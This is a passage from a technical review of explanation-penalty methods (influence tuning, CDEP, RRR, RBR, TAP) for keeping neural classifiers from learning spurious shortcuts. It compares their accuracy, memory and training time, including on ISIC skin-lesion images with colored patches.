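Training alternates between the two losses instead of adding them. In the reported experiments, each cycle consisted of 50 ordinary steps on the labels followed by a few passes over the influence loss. Each pass used 75 or 100 probes, with three or five examples in each group.

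### Embedding tuning

Han and Tsvetkov also tested a simpler version that computes influence from only a few weights. BERT condenses a text into a vector $h$, its embedding, and a final layer multiplies this by a row of weights for each class. For the row belonging to the correct class, the gradient of the loss is $(p-1)h$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. The factor $p-1$ is negative for every example, so it drops out of the cosine:

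$$\mathcal I_{\text{proj}}(z,z')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

The influence of one example on another is now the similarity of their embeddings. Minimizing $J$ makes a text as similar, on average, to texts of its class that share its shortcut value as to those that don't. Updating the weights takes only an ordinary backward pass, because the score no longer contains a derivative.

### A controlled test on text

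The first dataset, TextLen, follows the example of long and short sentences. Han and Tsvetkov trimmed 1,500 sentences to average lengths of 15 or 25 words and added the word "Negative." or "Positive." at the start. The added word matched the class 90% of the time in the training data but only half the time in the test data, where it was useless for prediction. The lengths of the two classes overlap, so no classifier could be perfect.

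The second dataset, MSGS, comes from linguistics. The correct label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "the boy who hugged a cat is sneezing". The shortcut is to check whether the sentence begins with "the" or "a", which gives the right answer for all but about 15 of the 5,000 training sentences (99.7%) and for 66.7% of the test sentences.

The table lists test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The adversarial baseline trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut from BERT's embedding, and trains BERT to make that classifier fail.

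| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| Influence tuning | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Added word removed from the data | 85.0 | not tested |

On TextLen, influence tuning closed half the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and training without the shortcut, and embedding tuning closed a little over two thirds. Both methods' improvements over ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant on both datasets. Han and Tsvetkov say that their method also significantly outperforms adversarial training, but the tests they report compare each method only with ordinary fine-tuning.

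They also tracked the difference in influence between the two groups, averaged over 40 probes. On TextLen it ended at 0.093 after ordinary training and 0.035 after influence tuning, compared with 0.019 for a network that never saw the added words. The difference dropped almost to zero in each round of influence tuning and grew again during the ordinary steps that followed. Ordinary training on the labels thus kept moving the network back toward the shortcut, and the final result depends on the balance between the two kinds of step.

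That balance was easier to find here than it would be in practice, because Han and Tsvetkov chose their settings with a validation set, and in TextLen's validation set the added word was as useless as in the test set.

The method also requires the shortcut value of each example it samples. When Han and Tsvetkov provided these values for only 5% of the training data, influence tuning still reached 78.2% on TextLen and 81.7% on MSGS. They conclude that 5% to 20% is enough to beat the baselines, but both 5% scores are slightly below those of adversarial training, which used the values for every example. The MSGS results were also erratic. Influence tuning scored 93.6% with half the values and 88.2% with all of them.

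Some of the restricted runs failed to fit even the training data, and the averages exclude them. At least three of the five runs succeeded in each case. Excluding the failed runs is defensible because a user could spot one from its training accuracy and start again, but the averages then don't reflect the extra training that restarts require.

### How accurate influence estimates are

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training examples one at a time and retraining. For logistic regression on digits, the predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86. That network had not reached a minimum, so they had to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it.

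Kinks in the loss caused larger errors. The hinge loss is flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other, and its second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to that kink, so the estimates were far too large. Replacing the hinge with a smooth approximation raised the correlation to 0.95. ReLU networks have a similar kink at every hidden unit.

Later studies found that the agreement often does not hold in larger networks. Han and Tsvetkov cite one of them, by Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi, as a reason for caution. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) traces the mismatch to several causes, including training that stops before it reaches a minimum. It finds that the estimates instead often give a fairly good approximation of how the network would change if it also had to stay close to its current weights and predictions.

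*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Most image classifiers fall into this range, but the problem occurs even in logistic regression. The paper proposes a corrected version that takes little extra computation.

Underestimating the effect of a set is a serious weakness when dealing with shortcuts. In DecoyMNIST, all 60,000 training images have the telltale patch. Changing the patch in one of them would hardly affect what the network learns, because it can still learn the same rule from the others. The influence of that patch can therefore be tiny even if the network relies on nothing else. The hospital example worked because only four patients carried the shortcut. Koh and Liang leave open how to handle changes to a whole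 group of examples, which a common shortcut would require.

*Explaining undesirable model behavior* reports that in 2023 researchers scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the most influential training texts were related to the output in meaning, not just in wording. The scaling relied on better approximations of the Hessian, the part of the formula that both RBR and influence tuning leave out. Work on faster methods has continued into 2026.

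These studies therefore neither support nor refute the two penalties directly. An accurate influence estimate for a large language model is no reason to trust RBR's score, which lacks the inverse Hessian and any link to a particular prediction. RBR has to be judged by how its networks perform, and that evidence is mixed. Influence tuning depends less on accurate estimates, because it only has to detect whether two groups of examples affect a probe differently. Embedding tuning did about as well with a score that does not estimate the effect of retraining, so the benefit probably comes from making the network treat the two groups alike.

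More recent work on shortcuts has used influence estimates to choose training data instead of shaping the loss. Jung, Song and colleagues use influence functions to find training examples that contradict a shortcut, as one would look for mislabeled examples. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024) identifies the training examples behind a model's failures on particular groups. It reports better accuracy on the worst-served group than standard methods, and results that match methods with group labels for the training data. To select data, an estimate only has to rank the examples roughly correctly. A penalty requires more accurate estimates, because the network trains against the score and can lower it by exploiting errors in the estimate.

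## Memory and training time

An explanation penalty adds no computation after training, whereas erasing the background requires running a second network for every prediction. When Bassi and colleagues timed both on the same graphics card, the ISNet classified 353 X-rays per second and the erasing pipeline classified 207. During training, however, a penalty can make each pass through the data take more than ten times as long and can exhaust the card's memory.

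### What training has to keep

In ordinary training, the weights and their gradients take up the same amount of memory for any batch size. Training also stores every layer's activations for each image in the batch, because the backward pass uses them to compute the weight gradients. Explanation penalties mainly increase the memory used for each image, so the extra memory grows with both the batch size and the depth of the network.

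CDEP stores the two streams $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at every layer. With one feature group, training therefore keeps about three sets of activations in memory, one from the ordinary forward pass and two from the decomposition. Each additional group adds two sets. The number of classes hardly matters, because a single decomposition gives a score for every logit.

The gradient penalty (RRR) uses double backpropagation, so it must keep its first backward pass in memory, which adds roughly one set of activations. It also requires up to three extra passes through the network: down to the pixels to compute the gradient, back up through the recorded backward pass, and down again through the forward pass.

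Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that penalizing the gradient of every output separately multiplies this work by the number of classes. RRR avoids this by summing the log probabilities before differentiating. Etmann also derives rules that save up to a third of the work for penalties on every output when the activation function is piecewise linear, like ReLU.

A penalty on LRP heatmaps has the same structure as RRR, but the original ISNet needs a separate relevance pass for each class. RBR uses three nested rounds of differentiation, so it has to retain two backward passes.

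The table shows how the extra memory and time grow. "Linear" means that doubling the number doubles the extra cost.

| Penalty | Extra material kept for each image | Depth | Feature groups | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEP | Two streams of activations per group | Linear | Linear | Constant |
| RRR | One backward pass | Linear | Constant | Constant |
| Original ISNet | One relevance pass per class | Linear | Constant | Linear |
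| Selective or Stochastic ISNet | One relevance pass | Linear | Constant | Constant |
| Dual ISNet | Two relevance passes | Linear | Constant | Constant |
| RBR | Two nested backward passes | Linear | Constant | Constant |

Training can use less memory if it takes more time. The CDEP loss is a sum over feature groups, so the software can process one group, add its weight gradients to a running total and free the memory before it starts the next. The original ISNet does something similar with its heatmaps when memory runs out.

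### CDEP's claim and its measurement

Rieger and colleagues list "much lower memory usage" among CDEP's advantages over gradient-based penalties. They argue that even the simplest gradient-based method more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch, while CDEP adds only a small constant amount. However, CDEP used more memory than the gradient-based penalties in their own test on DecoyMNIST, with batches of 64 images on a Titan X graphics card.

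| Training | Memory (GB) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.027 | 4.7 |
| RRR | 0.046 | 11.2 |
| Expected gradients | 0.046 | 17.8 |
| CDEP | 0.068 | 17.1 |

Training with CDEP took about 50% longer than training with RRR and used about 50% more memory. CDEP used 2.5 times as much memory as training without a penalty, and RRR used 1.7 times as much.

These ratios are close to what we would expect from the stored activations. The network's roughly 230,000 weights, their gradients and the running averages kept by the Adam optimizer occupy about 0.004 GB. Subtracting this from each figure leaves 1.8 times the unpenalized amount for RRR and 2.8 times for CDEP, near the two and three sets of activations described above. Rieger and colleagues expect the ratios to change with the network and the batch size, since this fixed memory is a smaller share of the total in larger batches.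 But a larger batch would bring CDEP closer to three times the unpenalized memory, so CDEP would still use more.

In their results section, Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP needs similar computational resources to existing methods on this task. In that section, they claim greater efficiency only for networks whose early layers are frozen, meaning that their weights don't change during training.

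### Why frozen layers favor CDEP

Let $h(x)$ be the output of the frozen layers and $g_\theta$ the trainable rest of the network, so that a logit is $s=g_\theta(h(x))$. CDEP sends its two streams forward through the frozen layers and needs no derivatives there, so it can discard those layers' activations immediately. If training uses the same images and masks in every epoch, the streams at $h$ never change, and the software could compute them once and reuse them.

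RRR has no such shortcut through the early layers. By the chain rule, its input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}=J(x)^\top\,\nabla_h g_\theta(h),$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the pixels. Every update of $\theta$ changes the second factor. Each training step must therefore carry a new signal down through the frozen layers to the pixels, then up again to differentiate the penalty. A penalty on LRP relevance or an RBR score at the pixels has to cross the frozen layers for the same reason.

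The difference can be large. For a 224 × 224 color image, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 produce about 13.5 million activations, and the fully connected layers fewer than 10,000. Rieger and colleagues trained only the fully connected layers in their experiment on skin lesions, so CDEP had almost no activations to store for the backward pass. Memory limited RRR to batches of 16 images. They could not run expected gradients because it was too slow and needed too much memory. They give no memory or time figures for this experiment, so the size of CDEP's advantage is unknown.

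Small batches can also hinder the penalty. Etmann shows that a penalty on the gradients of a ReLU network can jump when a tiny change in the weights switches a unit on or off, and finds that averaging over a batch eases the problem. Batches of 16 provide less averaging than larger ones. With RRR, Rieger and colleagues had to use a low learning rate because a higher one made the loss undefined, and the memory limit kept them from trying more settings. The memory a penalty needs can therefore affect how well researchers tune it, and so the accuracy they report.

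Freezing the early layers saves work but prevents training from changing what they detect. Suppose a frozen unit computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, where $x_1$ comes from the lesion and $x_2$ from a colored patch. Any later weight applied to $h$ acts on both. The penalty can make the network ignore the unit, which also discards its information about the lesion, but it cannot separate the two inputs. Freezing therefore suits cases where the pretrained features already represent the shortcut separately from the object. A network trained from the first layer can learn new features, but CDEP must then store both streams throughout the network.

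### Measurements on deeper networks

In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) measured the speed and memory use of RRR and RBR on three common image networks. They also introduced the targeted activation penalty (TAP), a faster alternative that uses less memory. The table gives speed in batches per second and memory in gigabytes, for batches of 16 images of 224 × 224 pixels on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory.

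| Network and measure | No penalty | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, speed | 12.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, memory | 4.4 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-18, speed | 38.5 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-18, memory | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| DenseNet-121, speed | 11.6 | 3.0 | out of memory | 12.0 |
| DenseNet-121, memory | 4.4 | 9.2 | over 10 | 4.5 |

RRR more than doubled memory use on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, as Rieger and colleagues had warned, but raised it by only 28% on ResNet-18. RBR ran out of memory on DenseNet-121, so Zhang and colleagues trained that network with batches of eight. On VGG-16, RBR used less memory than RRR despite its additional derivative. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this result, which shows that counting derivatives is not enough to predict memory use precisely.

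RBR took 1.5 times as long per batch as RRR on VGG-16 and 1.7 times as long on ResNet-18. The ratio was only 1.3 in the DecoyMNIST runs of Shao and colleagues, which used CPUs and a network with two hidden layers of ten and five units. When RBR needs fewer epochs, as it did in those runs, this could offset some of the extra time per batch.

Searching for a penalty weight multiplies the training time, because each value requires a new training run. In the extended version of the TAP paper (2023), tuning EfficientNet-B0, a network with 237 layers, on knee X-rays took a total of 4 hours of GPU time with TAP, 50 with RRR and 140 with RBR. Zhang and colleagues left out other RRR and RBR experiments on this type of network because they ran out of time.

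### The targeted activation penalty

Convolutional layers roughly preserve positions, so the activations in the top left corner of a layer respond mainly to the top left corner of the image. TAP relies on this to penalize the activations at the position of the marked shortcut directly, without computing an attribution.

At layer $l$, TAP first adds up the activations of all channels at each position:

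$$A^l=\sum_c \mathrm{ReLU}(Z^l_c),$$

where $Z^l_c$ is channel $c$ before the ReLU. It then shrinks the mask $M$ to the size of the layer. Because activations near the edge of a mark also respond to it, the shrinking function $D$ first widens the marked region by one pixel on each side. The penalty is the average over $L$ layers of the activation inside the mask:

$$L_{\text{TAP}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\|_1.$$

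The forward pass already produces everything in this formula, so TAP needs only the ordinary backward pass. It increased the time per batch by at most 5% and memory use by at most 0.1 GB. On DenseNet-121 it ran slightly faster than unpenalized training, presumably because of measurement noise. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues penalized only a few layers spread across the depth, such as the outputs of the four main blocks of ResNet-18.

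A theorem connects TAP to RRR. A ReLU that is off has a derivative of zero, so if training switches off every unit in a layer that can respond to a given pixel, the layer's gradient with respect to that pixel is also zero. The theorem applies at the minimum of the activation penalty alone, whereas training balances that penalty against the classification loss. The zero gradient also holds only while those units stay off, and a unit that is off for one mark may switch on for another.

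Like penalties on Grad-CAM, TAP may be vulnerable to spurious mapping in late layers, where an activation over the object can respond to a mark in the corner. Penalizing early layers should help because units there respond only to small regions, so training can block information about the mark before it reaches activations over the object.

### Did the networks drop the shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues added letters to a corner of chest and knee X-rays. In 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" marked normal lungs and "XYZ" marked pneumonia. In 8,260 knee X-rays, five letter groups marked five grades of osteoarthritis. One version of the test images kept the letters as in training, and another swapped them on the chest X-rays and randomized them on the knee X-rays. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

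Each cell below gives the score with the original letters, then with the changed ones. Chest scores are F1 out of 100 (higher is better), and knee scores are the average error in grades (lower is better). The networks in the first results column were trained without letters.

| Images and network | Clean training data | No penalty | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, VGG-16 | 91.6 / 91.3 | 98.6 / 71.7 | 93.6 / 92.8 | 97.4 / 82.5 | 93.0 / 92.2 |
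| Chest, ResNet-18 | 92.5 / 91.9 | 97.4 / 71.1 | 92.2 / 89.1 | 92.7 / 92.3 | 92.6 / 92.3 |
| Chest, DenseNet-121 | 94.2 / 94.3 | 99.4 / 42.6 | 99.4 / 42.9 | 95.2 / 92.2 | 94.1 / 94.5 |
| Knee, VGG-16 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 1.59 | 0.28 / 1.17 | 0.41 / 1.42 | 0.40 / 0.59 |
| Knee, ResNet-18 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 1.64 | 0.82 / 1.22 | 0.26 / 1.30 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Knee, DenseNet-121 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 1.65 | 1.18 / 1.23 | 0.76 / 1.32 | 0.60 / 0.62 |

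When the letters on the knee images changed, neither RRR nor RBR came close to the error of a network trained on clean data. TAP came close on all three networks, although VGG-16 still made some use of the letters. On the chest images, TAP worked on every network, but RRR failed on DenseNet-121 and RBR failed on VGG-16.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to depth, but on the chest images RBR succeeded on the deepest of the three networks and failed on the shallowest. RRR's failure on DenseNet-121 may be due to tuning. The search selected a penalty weight of $10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for the other two networks, and the scores are almost the same as with no penalty. On the knee images, the DenseNet-121 trained with RRR seems to have lost the ability to grade knees at all. Its errors were about 1.2 in both tests, close to those of other runs that learned almost nothing.

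The activations offer more direct evidence that a gradient penalty can hide reliance on a shortcut. For each network, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the letters' area had input gradients in the strongest quarter, and how much had activations in the strongest quarter in each of four layers. In the VGG-16 trained with RRR on knee images, only 2% of the letters' area had strong input gradients, but all of it had strong activations in the last of the four layers. That network's error quadrupled when the letters changed. With TAP, 6% of the letters' area had strong activations in the same layer.

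Strong activations in early layers are much weaker evidence than those in the last layer that a network's prediction depends on the letters. Networks trained without letters also responded strongly to them in early layers, but the response mostly disappeared by the last layer. TAP suppresses the early responses too, which is more than it needs to do to make the prediction independent of the letters.

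TAP did not perform best in every test. On a version of MNIST with gray patches, its accuracy with randomized patches was 97.9%, slightly below RBR's 98.2% and RRR's 98.7%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the letters with a stripe at the side of the image, TAP again worked on the chest images. But on the knee images, its DenseNet-121 had an error of 0.53 with the original stripes and 0.85 with changed ones, so it still relied on the stripes to some extent. The changed letters and stripes were also of kinds already present in the training images, so these experiments did not test how TAP handles an unfamiliar mark.

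### The cost of the masks

Masks add work when experts must draw them, so Zhang and colleagues tested masks from a "teacher", a ResNet-18 trained on a small set of images without the shortcut. They computed the teacher's input gradients on the contaminated images, and the mask covers the pixels with the weakest gradients. These pixels should include the letters, because the teacher never learned to use them.

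For the chest images, a teacher trained on 1% of the data, about 50 images, was enough. With the letters changed, TAP reached an F1 of 93.5 on DenseNet-121, compared with 30.2 with random masks. The teacher scored only 66.8, so it could find irrelevant regions without being a good classifier. TAP did worse on the knee images. VGG-16's error rose from 0.21 with the original letters to 0.89 with the changed ones, and ResNet-18 hardly learned the task. RRR and RBR generally did worse than TAP with these imprecise masks.

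The approach still requires images known to be free of the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also chose every penalty weight using validation images in which they had changed the shortcut, which requires identifying it first.

### Costs across the three families

No published experiment, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to measure CDEP, an LRP penalty and RBR on the same network and hardware. Friedrich and colleagues compared CDEP, RBR and RRR under one protocol, but not an LRP penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested neither CDEP nor LRP.

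Timings for all three families include RRR, so it can serve as a rough common reference. CDEP took 1.5 times as long as RRR on DecoyMNIST, and RBR took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, depending on the network. On a three-class X-ray task, Bassi and colleagues report 1,300 seconds per epoch for the original ISNet, 900 for RRR (a ratio of 1.4) and 240 for an ordinary DenseNet121.

The slowdown from RRR, the reference method, is fairly stable on that architecture, at a factor of 3.8 in the figures from Bassi and colleagues and 3.9 in those from Zhang and colleagues. On other networks, the factor ranged from 2.4 to 4.7. The similar ratios for the three families also depend on the tasks. CDEP had one patch to penalize and would have a higher ratio with more, as would the ISNet with more than its three classes.

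## Colored patches in skin-lesion images

Most of these experiments use artificial shortcuts, but some datasets contain unplanned ones. A much-studied example is in the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection of skin-lesion photographs for research on cancer diagnosis. About half of its photographs of benign lesions show a brightly colored patch near the lesion, but none of its photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore classify the benign images with patches correctly without using the lesion. If a doctor photographs a cancer beside such a patch, the network may classify it as benign.

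### Adding and removing patches

Rieger and colleagues call the patches band-aids, but Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify them as color calibration charts. The patches carry no medical information about the lesion.

Nauta and colleagues measured how much an ordinary network depends on the patches. They followed the released code for CDEP, the penalty on contextual decomposition scores, but left out the penalty. They used 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images, 8,973 of them with patches, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. After training a VGG-16, they altered the test images. They used an inpainting network to replace each patch in benign images with artificial skin, and they pasted patches cut from benign images into malignant ones. They discarded images in which the pasted patch covered part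 of the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

They trained a second network on images in which inpainting had removed all the patches. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Trained on original images | Trained on inpainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |
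| Malignant, unaltered | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1 | 51.2 |

The pasted patches had by far the largest effect. With them, the ordinary network missed about four fifths of the cancers, up from about a ninth. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same areas instead, the predictions changed little, so the errors came from the patches themselves rather than from the loss of what they covered.

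Removing patches from benign images had less effect. The network classified 78.8% of the altered images correctly, compared with 53.7% of benign images that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are more obviously benign. If so, a network could score well on the patch images whether or not it used the patches.

The second network had never seen a patch in training, yet pasted patches still made it miss many more cancers. An unfamiliar object can apparently push a prediction toward "benign" even when the network has not learned to associate it with a diagnosis. Removing a shortcut from the training data therefore does not necessarily teach a network to ignore it. An explanation penalty may have an advantage because it keeps the patches in the training images and sets their target contribution to zero.

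Inpainting may also have introduced a weak shortcut, because only benign training images contained inpainted areas. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of the patch-free test images, the second network's accuracy on malignant images fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary network. They saw no strong bias toward treating artificial skin as benign, but the larger drop is consistent with a small bias.

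### CDEP on ISIC

Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant, after excluding 2,247 without a certain diagnosis. They generated the masks automatically. SLIC, a standard algorithm, divided each image into segments of similar color, and a patch usually formed its own segment. A program then selected the segments whose average color differed substantially from what the authors call typical Caucasian skin.

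Nauta and colleagues reused these masks and found that some did not cover the whole patch, so they widened each one before inpainting. A CDEP penalty on the original masks would not penalize any uncovered edge. The color rule also relies on the skin being light. On darker skin, it could mark healthy skin as a patch and miss a patch whose color is close to that of light skin.

Rieger and colleagues used a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only its fully connected layers, and weighted the loss so that the two classes counted equally. They compared CDEP with the gradient penalty (RRR) and with two unpenalized networks, one trained on all the images and one trained only on images without patches. The table shows the ROC AUC and the F1 score out of 100, averaged over three runs.

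| Training | AUC, patch-free test images | F1 | AUC, all test images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 56 | 0.93 | 56 |
| No penalty, patch images dropped | 0.88 | 59 | 0.93 | 58 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.75 | 46 | 0.86 | 44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 61 | 0.94 | 60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but its lead is small. On patch-free images, it raised the AUC by 0.02 and F1 by 5 points over ordinary training. The standard deviations between runs were below 0.006 for AUC and 1.2 points for F1, so the improvement is probably real. CDEP's lead over the network trained without patch images is only 0.01 in AUC and 2 points in F1. This comparison is more relevant because anyone who can generate the masks can also drop the images that contain a patch. With three runs and rounded figures, CDEP has at most a slight advantage in accuracy here.

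RRR did much worse than no penalty at all, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients makes it harder for the network to learn relevant features. But the comparison was uneven. Because of limited memory and an unstable loss, they had to train RRR with small batches and a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousandth of the 0.01 listed in the general settings for the ISIC networks.

Nauta and colleagues used the same low learning rate of 0.00001. Without any penalty, their VGG-16 reached an AUC of 0.89 and an F1 of 49 on the full test set. Those scores are closer to RRR's 0.86 and 44 than to the 0.93 and 56 of the unpenalized network in the CDEP experiment. The learning rate could therefore explain more than half of RRR's deficit, though the comparison is loose because the two studies divided the images differently.

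### Why these scores cannot expose reliance on patches

Suppose a network gives each image the malignancy score

$$s=q-c\,p,$$

where $q$ summarizes the lesion, $p$ is 1 if the image has a patch and 0 otherwise, and $c\ge 0$ sets how strongly the network relies on patches. On patch-free images, $p$ is always zero, so the scores are identical for every $c$. On the full test set, only benign images have patches, so a larger $c$ can only improve the ranking. Neither test penalizes the network for using the patch.

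Reliance on patches can still lower the patch-free scores indirectly, because a network that classifies half of the benign images by their patches may learn less about what benign lesions look like. But in the table, dropping the patch images raised the AUC only from 0.87 to 0.88, which suggests that this effect was weak.

The published scores also allow a closer look at the patch images. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. If a share $w$ of the benign images has patches, the AUC on all images is a weighted average:

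$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}}=w\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{patch}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{free}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{patch}}$ compares the malignant images with the benign ones that have a patch, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{free}}$ compares them with the rest. Nauta and colleagues counted patches in 46% of the benign images. With $w=0.46$, the unpenalized network has

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{patch}}=\frac{0.93-0.54\times0.87}{0.46}\approx1.00.$$

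The same calculation gives 1.00 for CDEP and 0.99 for each of the other two networks, with a rounding error of up to about 0.02. All four networks, including the one trained without patch images, therefore separated the patch images from the cancers almost perfectly. On this measure, a network that ignored the patches would score about the same as one that depended on them.

Rieger and colleagues did not test their networks on images of a malignant lesion beside a patch. Nauta and colleagues did, but only with networks trained without a penalty. The direct evidence that CDEP reduced reliance on patches is Grad-CAM heatmaps in which the patches looked less important after training with the penalty. This evidence is somewhat independent because Grad-CAM differs from the explanation that CDEP penalizes. But Grad-CAM missed the planted shapes in the dog experiment with GAIN, so a heatmap that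 does not highlight a patch does not prove that the network ignores it.

Rieger and colleagues also noticed that patches received less importance when their color was very different from light skin. They suggest that the network can identify such patches more easily. Alternatively, the color rule may have found those patches more reliably, so the penalty applied to them more often.

### Results without a pretrained network

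Heo and colleagues used the same images and masks but a different network and measure. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers from random weights. They measured accuracy separately on benign images without a patch, benign images with a patch, and malignant images. Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of these three accuracies.

They also tested networks trained to classify correctly when the masked pixels change. One version searches for the most harmful change to those pixels. Another computes bounds that cover every change up to a given size. The table gives accuracy in percent over three runs. The worst group can differ between runs, so the last column can be lower than any of the averages before it.

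| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Harmful changes | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Bounds on all changes | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Harmful changes plus RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |

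Heo and colleagues write that CDEP beat ordinary training on worst-group accuracy but did not beat RRR, which contradicts the original CDEP result. In their figures, the two methods tie on this measure, with CDEP ahead by 0.7 points and a much larger spread between runs. CDEP trails RRR only on average accuracy, at 73.4% against 76.4%. Even that gap is doubtful, because the three group accuracies listed for CDEP average 77.7%.

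CDEP did not keep the large lead over RRR that it had in the original experiment. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of measures and to the pretrained VGG-16, which they left out so that all methods would start equally. Pretraining could well matter for CDEP, because ImageNet features may already represent a colored patch separately from a lesion, whereas a small network has to learn both from the skin images. The difference could also arise because RRR no longer had to run with the restrictive settings of the earlier study.

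Neither penalty clearly improved diagnosis. CDEP raised accuracy on patch-free benign images by 16 points but lowered it on malignant images by 17. The average of those two groups was 67.8% for the unpenalized network, 67.2% for CDEP and 65.2% for RRR. Raising the threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant could produce nearly the same pattern. Such a change raises worst-group accuracy by spreading the errors more evenly, but the penalized networks missed more malignant lesions than the unpenalized one.

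The combination of harmful changes and RRR did better, with an average of 70.0% on the same two groups.

Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patches more directly by replacing them in benign images with a uniform skin-like color. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained on harmful changes, but only from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with bounds. The two networks had almost equal worst-group accuracy before the replacement (64.4% and 64.2%), so networks that match on that measure can apparently differ a great deal in how much they use the patch. However, the results after removal varied by about 17 points between runs, which makes the ranking uncertain. Heo and colleagues do not report this test for CDEP or for RRR alone.

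### When accuracy and heatmaps disagree

Friedrich and colleagues included ISIC images from 2019 in their comparison of methods that learn from feedback on explanations. They also tested RBR, the penalty based on influence functions, which Heo and colleagues left out because its code was not public. Besides test accuracy, they measured how strongly each network's explanations highlighted the patches. They produced the explanations with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an image. The last three columns of the table give the patch scores in percent, where lower is better.

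| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RBR | 80.3 ± 5.6 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |

No penalty raised accuracy, and RBR lowered it by eight points. The shortcut also works in the test images, so a network that stopped using it would not necessarily score higher. Accuracy is also a coarse measure on data this unbalanced. In the set that Rieger and colleagues used, a classifier that labeled every lesion benign would be right 89% of the time.

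Friedrich and colleagues take the lower patch scores as evidence that the methods work even where accuracy does not improve. For CDEP, the three explanation methods give mixed results. Its Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2 to 5.4, the largest drop in the table, while its LIME score rose slightly. The original CDEP experiment also used Grad-CAM for its favorable heatmaps. LIME changes parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, so it comes closer to testing whether a network relies on the patch, but its scores were high for every network in the table. Without images in which the patch points to the wrong class, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

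### Small gradients everywhere

The gradient penalty has a known loophole, which is that a network can satisfy it by shrinking its gradients over the whole image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, report signs of this on ISIC. They trained a small convolutional network from random weights and tested a stronger version of RRR, which penalizes the largest gradient that can occur inside the mask when the masked pixels change:

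$$L=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

The mask $m$ covers the patch, $\xi$ is a change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. Ordinary RRR checks the gradient only at the training image, where $\xi=0$. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations: random sampling, a directed search and a guaranteed upper bound.

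| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
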